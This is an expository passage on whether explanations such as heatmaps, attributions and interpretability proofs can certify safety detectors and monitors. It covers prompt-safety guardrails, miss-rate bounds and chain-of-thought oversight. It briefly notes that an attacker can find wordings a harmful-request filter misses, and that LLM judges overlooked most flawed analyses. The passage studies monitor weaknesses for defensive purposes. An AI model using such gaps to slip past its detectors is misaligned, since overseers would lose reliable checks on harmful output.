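Engineers can train a detector to produce explanations instead of explaining it after training. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LEG, a detector that classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe and labels the words behind the verdict. Both outputs come from the same transformer, so the explanation takes almost no extra computation. The largest version needs about 15 milliseconds per prompt on a high-end GPU. LIME, by contrast, ran the detector on 1,500 altered copies of each prompt.

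Islam and Surdeanu got training labels for the words by asking GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and then why it was unsafe. If it gave the correct verdict both times, even though one question assumed the wrong one, they kept the words it named in both answers. A person who labelled 50 prompts from each of three datasets agreed with these labels only moderately.

On the AEGIS2.0 dataset, the largest LEG matched GPT-4o-mini's word labels with an F1 score of 79.6 out of 100 (F1 weights precision and recall equally), compared with 45.9 for SHAP and 31.7 for LIME. Agreement with these labels measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A network trained only to label words scored 69.5, far above SHAP, even though it had no safety verdict to explain.

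LEG's architecture does not guarantee faithfulness either. The verdict and the word labels come from separate sets of weights, so LEG could learn to highlight words that its verdict does not depend on. Islam and Surdeanu therefore masked the words that LEG was most confident were unsafe and ran the detector again. For the largest version, trained and tested on the same dataset each time, the F1 scores for detecting unsafe prompts were:

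| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat0124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| 1 | 66.1 | 83.9 | 70.9 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 80.2 | 63.2 |
| 3 | 37.8 | 77.7 | 56.8 |

Removing the highlighted words tests their effect directly, and it shows that the verdicts depended on them, especially for AEGIS2.0. On WildGuardMix, the detector still caught most unsafe prompts without them, so three highlighted words often didn't fully explain a verdict.

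The results do not show whether masking other words would have had as much effect, because the comparison does not include random words or words chosen by SHAP or LIME. Masking can also change the correct answer. Without the word "kill", a request for help killing someone may no longer be unsafe, so a detector that calls it safe may be correct. Masking the same number of random content words, and separately SHAP's top words, would show how much LEG's explanations add.

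### Relevance as a steering signal

In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) use attributions to change a model's answers as it writes them. The models they study answer questions about images or sounds and sometimes describe things that are not there. They use the AttnLRP rules for transformers to measure how much relevance goes to the image or sound and how much to the text.

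Before the model writes each token, the method slightly changes numbers stored in the model's attention layers. It chooses changes that increase the relevance of the image or sound, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original predictions. This usually takes seven rounds, and the method discards the changes before the next token.

The method raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model, from 79.8% to 87.9% on yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. When the model wrote captions, the share of sentences that mentioned a non-existent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the captions mentioned fewer of the objects that were there.

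Allouche and Keshet go beyond displaying heatmaps and report that changing the relevance changes the model's predictions. But an intervention can be useful even if the relevance scores are not faithful, because almost anything that strengthens the image's influence might reduce these errors. Two earlier methods that do not use relevance, MemVR and V-ITI, reached 86.9% and 87.0% on the same questions.

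They also measured how much of the image's relevance fell inside a box around the object. On 100 photographs, this share rose from 27% to 35%, although the method had no information about the box. But like the pointing game, this check measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The relevance scores might also work as an alarm for hallucinations, since Allouche and Keshet found that hallucinations often occur when the model relies less on the image or sound. But their benchmarks measure how much the answers improve, not how many hallucinations such an alarm would catch or how many correct answers it would flag.

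## Can a qualitative explanation certify how a detector behaves?

Formal verification can provide a certificate. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define it as proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a chosen set. Quantitative verification instead calculates the proportion of inputs for which the property holds. A reviewer who remarks that a filter's heatmaps "highlight the insults" specifies neither a set of inputs nor a proportion.

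The argument that heatmaps cannot certify a detector has four premises:

- A certificate has to limit the detector's errors over a stated set or distribution of inputs.
- A heatmap describes the detector's output for one input.
- It shows where the score came from, which leaves open whether the score was right.
- The heatmaps that people inspect are not a random sample of the cases that the detector will meet.

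A heatmap can be correct even when the detector fails to flag something it should. Suppose a toxicity filter has a threshold of 0.5 and gives the comment "You are an idiot" a score of 0.4, all of it from the word "idiot". A faithful heatmap would highlight "idiot", the same word a moderator would choose, but the filter would still let the comment through.

Reviewers also can't judge from a heatmap's appearance whether it is faithful to the model. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) introduces a form of relevance propagation with adjustable settings. With the settings that best located objects, it put 71% of a vision transformer's attribution on the object in the photograph, compared with 64% for the best existing method. But these heatmaps were less faithful than AttnLRP's, since replacing their highest-scoring pixels reduced the model's output less.

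People who review a monitor usually see only its alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, the detector raised 5,085 alarms, 90 of them real, and missed 10 unsafe cases. If there had been 180 unsafe cases and the detector had missed 90, its recall would have been 50% instead of 90%, but the reviewer could have seen the same alarms and heatmaps. Spot checks of unflagged cases find misses slowly. With 10 misses among 94,915 unflagged cases, a reviewer who checks 300 cases has about a 3% chance of finding a miss.

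Published heatmaps are also a selection. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports that papers on detecting AI-generated pictures typically print a few heatmaps as illustrations. Readers cannot tell whether such a heatmap is informative or would highlight the same area, such as the centre, in any picture. It is also unusually hard to test whether these detectors rely on the highlighted area, because painting over it with an image generator adds the same traces that they detect.

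Reviewers could avoid the selection problem by drawing cases at random and finding out the correct verdict for each. They could then count the detector's errors to estimate its error rate, but they would not need heatmaps to do this.

### What 300 unsafe cases can establish

Suppose engineers test a detector on 300 unsafe cases, drawn independently from those it will meet in operation, and it flags all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

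(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the miss rate were above about 1%, a test with no misses would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the detector misses at most about 1% of unsafe cases. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, and a single miss raises it by more than half:

| Unsafe cases tested | Limit on the miss rate with no misses | Limit with one miss |
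|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

This calculation requires no knowledge of how the detector works, but collecting the cases can take a lot of work. If 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe, people have to check about 300,000 random cases to find 300 unsafe ones. Taking 300 confirmed cases from the detector's own alarms would require much less checking, but it couldn't show how often the detector misses unsafe cases, because the detector caught every case in that set.

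The limit also says nothing about false alarms. A detector that flags everything would pass, so engineers need a separate test on safe cases.

### What breaks the bound

The 1% limit holds only for the distribution the test cases came from. Suppose all 300 were in English, but 10% of the unsafe cases in operation are in other languages, and the detector misses half of those. Even if it misses only 1% of the English ones, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* observes that people often turn to explanations to restore their confidence when a model meets patients or data unlike those it was trained on. An explanation may help them identify what changed, but they need new test cases to set a new limit.

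Similar cases provide less evidence. If the 300 cases are ten paraphrases each of 30 conversations, and the detector always treats paraphrases alike, the test contains only 30 independent results, so the limit is 9.5%.

An opponent who adapts to the detector can get past it even if its miss rate is low. Suppose the detector misses 1% of the possible wordings of a harmful request. Someone who tries 100 random wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. The engineers' limit applied to requests drawn from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for wordings the detector misses.

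Engineers can also invalidate the bound by repeating the test. A detector with a miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If a team tests 20 such detectors on separate sets of cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and reporting only that one would be misleading. Repairing a detector after a miss and running the same 300 cases again is equally misleading, because the repair may work only for those cases.

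### Explanations as a source of tests

Besides measuring error rates, safety engineers list hazards, look for their causes, and check whether each precaution works. Explanations may help with all of this. Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli argue this in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), which starts from the difficulty of applying established safety methods to machine learning. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes their case study as a model that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. Jia and colleagues conclude that feature-importance scores and counterfactual examples (changed inputs that would get a different prediction) can help engineers check safety at several stages of development.

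Suppose the scores for such a model show that it relies heavily on a recent reduction in sedation. Doctors often reduce sedation because they already plan to remove the ventilator, so the model may be copying their decision instead of assessing the patient. An engineer could add this risk to the list of hazards and test the model on patients whose sedation the staff reduced for some other reason.

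A good suggestion can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose these patients make up 5% of those who still need a ventilator, and the model wrongly classifies 10% of them as ready to breathe on their own but makes no other mistakes of this kind. Its overall miss rate is then 0.5%. Testing 300 randomly chosen patients who need a ventilator would have a 78% chance of finding at least one miss, while testing only 30 from the suspect group would have a 96% chance.

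The suggestion can also lead to a more useful certificate. Only about 15 of 300 random patients would belong to the suspect group, so even if the detector missed none of them, the engineers could conclude only that its miss rate in the group is at most 18%. If they tested 300 randomly chosen members of the group and again found no misses, that limit would fall to 1%. If the attribution that suggested the group were wrong, the engineers would have wasted some time, but the new limit would still be valid because it would come from the test results.

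*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* goes further and concludes that explanations strongly support safety because experts can review decisions and judge whether the model made them reasonably. This argument is much weaker, because experts who judge whether an explanation seems reasonable are measuring its plausibility, and the earlier tests on spurious cues showed that plausibility can reveal very little.

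Critics in medicine mostly object to using explanations in decisions about individual patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to give doctors justified trust or transparency in these decisions. Boris Babic and colleagues say after-the-fact explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better (summarised in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*). *To explain or not to explain?*, on clinical decision support systems, reports the view that validated accuracy matters more to clinicians than explanations, and cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

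Ghassemi accepts some uses of explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Jia and colleagues propose something similar, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit the criticisms and defend explanations. They note that some experts object to including these methods in guidelines and standards at all.

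There is little sign that safety standards accept an explanation in place of measured performance. Even Gigiu's proposal for England's health service treats explanations as a supplement to other evidence. It would add them to the hazard log and validation evidence under the clinical safety standard DCB0129.

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers from carmakers, their suppliers and research institutes, lists pixel attribution alongside many other safety techniques, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, estimating uncertainty, running redundant networks and formal verification. Because most of these techniques address only one kind of weakness, the survey concludes that the safety argument for a complex system will often need several of them.

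### When understanding shortens a proof

Some explanations can form part of a certificate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs, so a computer can run each model on all of them. This gives each model's exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the models, without any understanding of how the models work.

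Gross and colleagues then worked out how the models do it. A model's attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the numbers with the most weight to the output. Using the structure of such models, Gross and colleagues proved that they could check only inputs with at most three different numbers. If a model is right on all the simpler inputs related to a given input, it must be right on that input too. Still shorter proofs group similar inputs together and assume the worst case within each group:

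| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group inputs and assume the worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without tracking shared causes | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how understanding can improve a guarantee. The weaker proof can give the same quantity different values in different parts of the model, as the simple verifier did with a reading in the two-sensor example. A technique that reduces this error doubled the guaranteed accuracy without noticeably lengthening the proof.

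The calculated number is a proven lower limit on accuracy for any model of this design, so a mistaken explanation lowers the number but cannot make the guarantee false. Two of the cruder proofs guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy for models that were almost always right. A wrong heatmap, in contrast, can look as convincing as a correct one.

However, these explanations describe a model's weights and apply to every input, whereas an attribution heatmap covers only one. They are examples of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the algorithm a network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of that field, concludes that attribution methods alone cannot determine what information a model uses.

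Even the good guarantees would be loose for a safety detector. The models were wrong on 0.08% of inputs, but the second proof in the table guarantees only that the error rate is at most 4.7%, almost 60 times as high. The gap tends to grow with the size of the network because small unexplained errors accumulate. Suppose 100 parts of a network each have an unexplained error of 0.01 that is equally likely to raise or lower the output. The errors would typically add up to about 0.1, but without information about their signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues call this a key obstacle, and their models had only one attention layer and no other layers between the input and the output.

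*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later proofs cover somewhat harder tasks, such as modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as on a clock). More detailed explanations again led to better guarantees, but researchers still had to write the proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. It explores building proofs from crosscoders, which break a network's activations into features shared between layers.

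Even if the proofs could scale, they would be hard to apply to a safety detector. Gross and colleagues' method can cover any performance that has a formal specification, such as finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal specification of "harmful request". Engineers could use cases labelled by people instead, but then they could run the detector on those cases without needing a proof.

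Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend findings about a transformer's attention from one input to all inputs within a limited distance of it. For example, they can certify that the tokens with the most attention stay the same. Like the certified heatmaps in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, this guarantee applies to an explanation near one input and does not limit how many cases a detector misses.

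### A proof without an explanation

A monitor can also have a proven property without explaining anything. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes one that warns when a driving network receives an input unlike its training data. In the simplest version, the engineer runs the network on all the training images and records the lowest and highest value of each monitored neuron. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if any of these neurons goes outside its recorded range.

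This caused too many false alarms on a laboratory race track, where the lighting changed slightly during the day. If a neuron's values ranged from 2 to 5 in training, a harmless change in brightness might raise its value to 5.1 and trigger an alarm. Cheng therefore widens the ranges before the monitor goes into use. For every training image, software calculates how far each neuron's value could move if every pixel changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. If this widened the example neuron's range to 1.7 to 5.4, a value of 5.1 would no longer trigger an alarm.

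As a result, the monitor provably never raises an alarm for an input within Δ of a training image. In the race-track test, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At ten images a second, that would mean a false alarm every 80 seconds on average instead of every 16. The monitor still detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as often as before.

The theorem rules out certain alarms but does not rule out any misses. Widening the ranges can only remove alarms, some of which could have been real. In the experiment, the monitor still detected hazards about as often as before, but the proof does not guarantee this elsewhere. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the theorem, and Cheng reports that some monitors with no false alarms gave few warnings at all. The theorem also does not guarantee that the network is right about inputs close to its training data. If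 the network misjudges a training image, the monitor will raise no alarm when a similar image appears on the road.

### Separate evidence for separate claims

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) study the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. They argue that showing that this text reflects the model's computation does not establish that a monitor can use it to detect a problem, or vice versa. Their experiments did not use heatmaps, but an attribution can likewise be faithful without enabling a monitor to detect problems.

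In one experiment, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in computer code. Li and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that was associated with identifying a flaw. Removing the signal along that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the direction affects the answer, though the difference is borderline statistically significant.

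Li and colleagues then asked three other language models to judge each analysis. These judges saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a correct reference answer, but their combined verdict was right only 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models tested, the judges rated only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. If engineers used judges like these to decide which of a detector's verdicts were wrong, they could record no misses in a test where the detector had made many.

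The other experiment had the opposite result. Li and colleagues told the model that an expert favoured a wrong answer, then tested whether a monitor could identify when the model switched to it. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, 11 with a switch and 11 without. But seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed, and a simple rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor. Even if the 11 switches had been a random sample, catching all of them would show only that the miss rate was at most 24%, with 95% confidence.

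Li and colleagues propose attaching a "licensing statement" to every claim of this kind. It lists the property claimed and the material examined, and marks each step of the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed only if the evidence supports every step it needs. For the expert-hint experiment, their statement permits using the monitor to flag switched answers in similar cases, but not presenting the written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer. A statement for ThirdEye could likewise license a claim about its recall in the simulator, but not the use of its heatmaps to explain alarms to a driver.

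Some developers of attribution methods already limit their claims in this way. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* calls its variant of Integrated Gradients "an analysis tool rather than a certification of model reliability" and warns that attributions can look plausible even when the model is unreliable. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves open whether its better test scores would help in any practical task.
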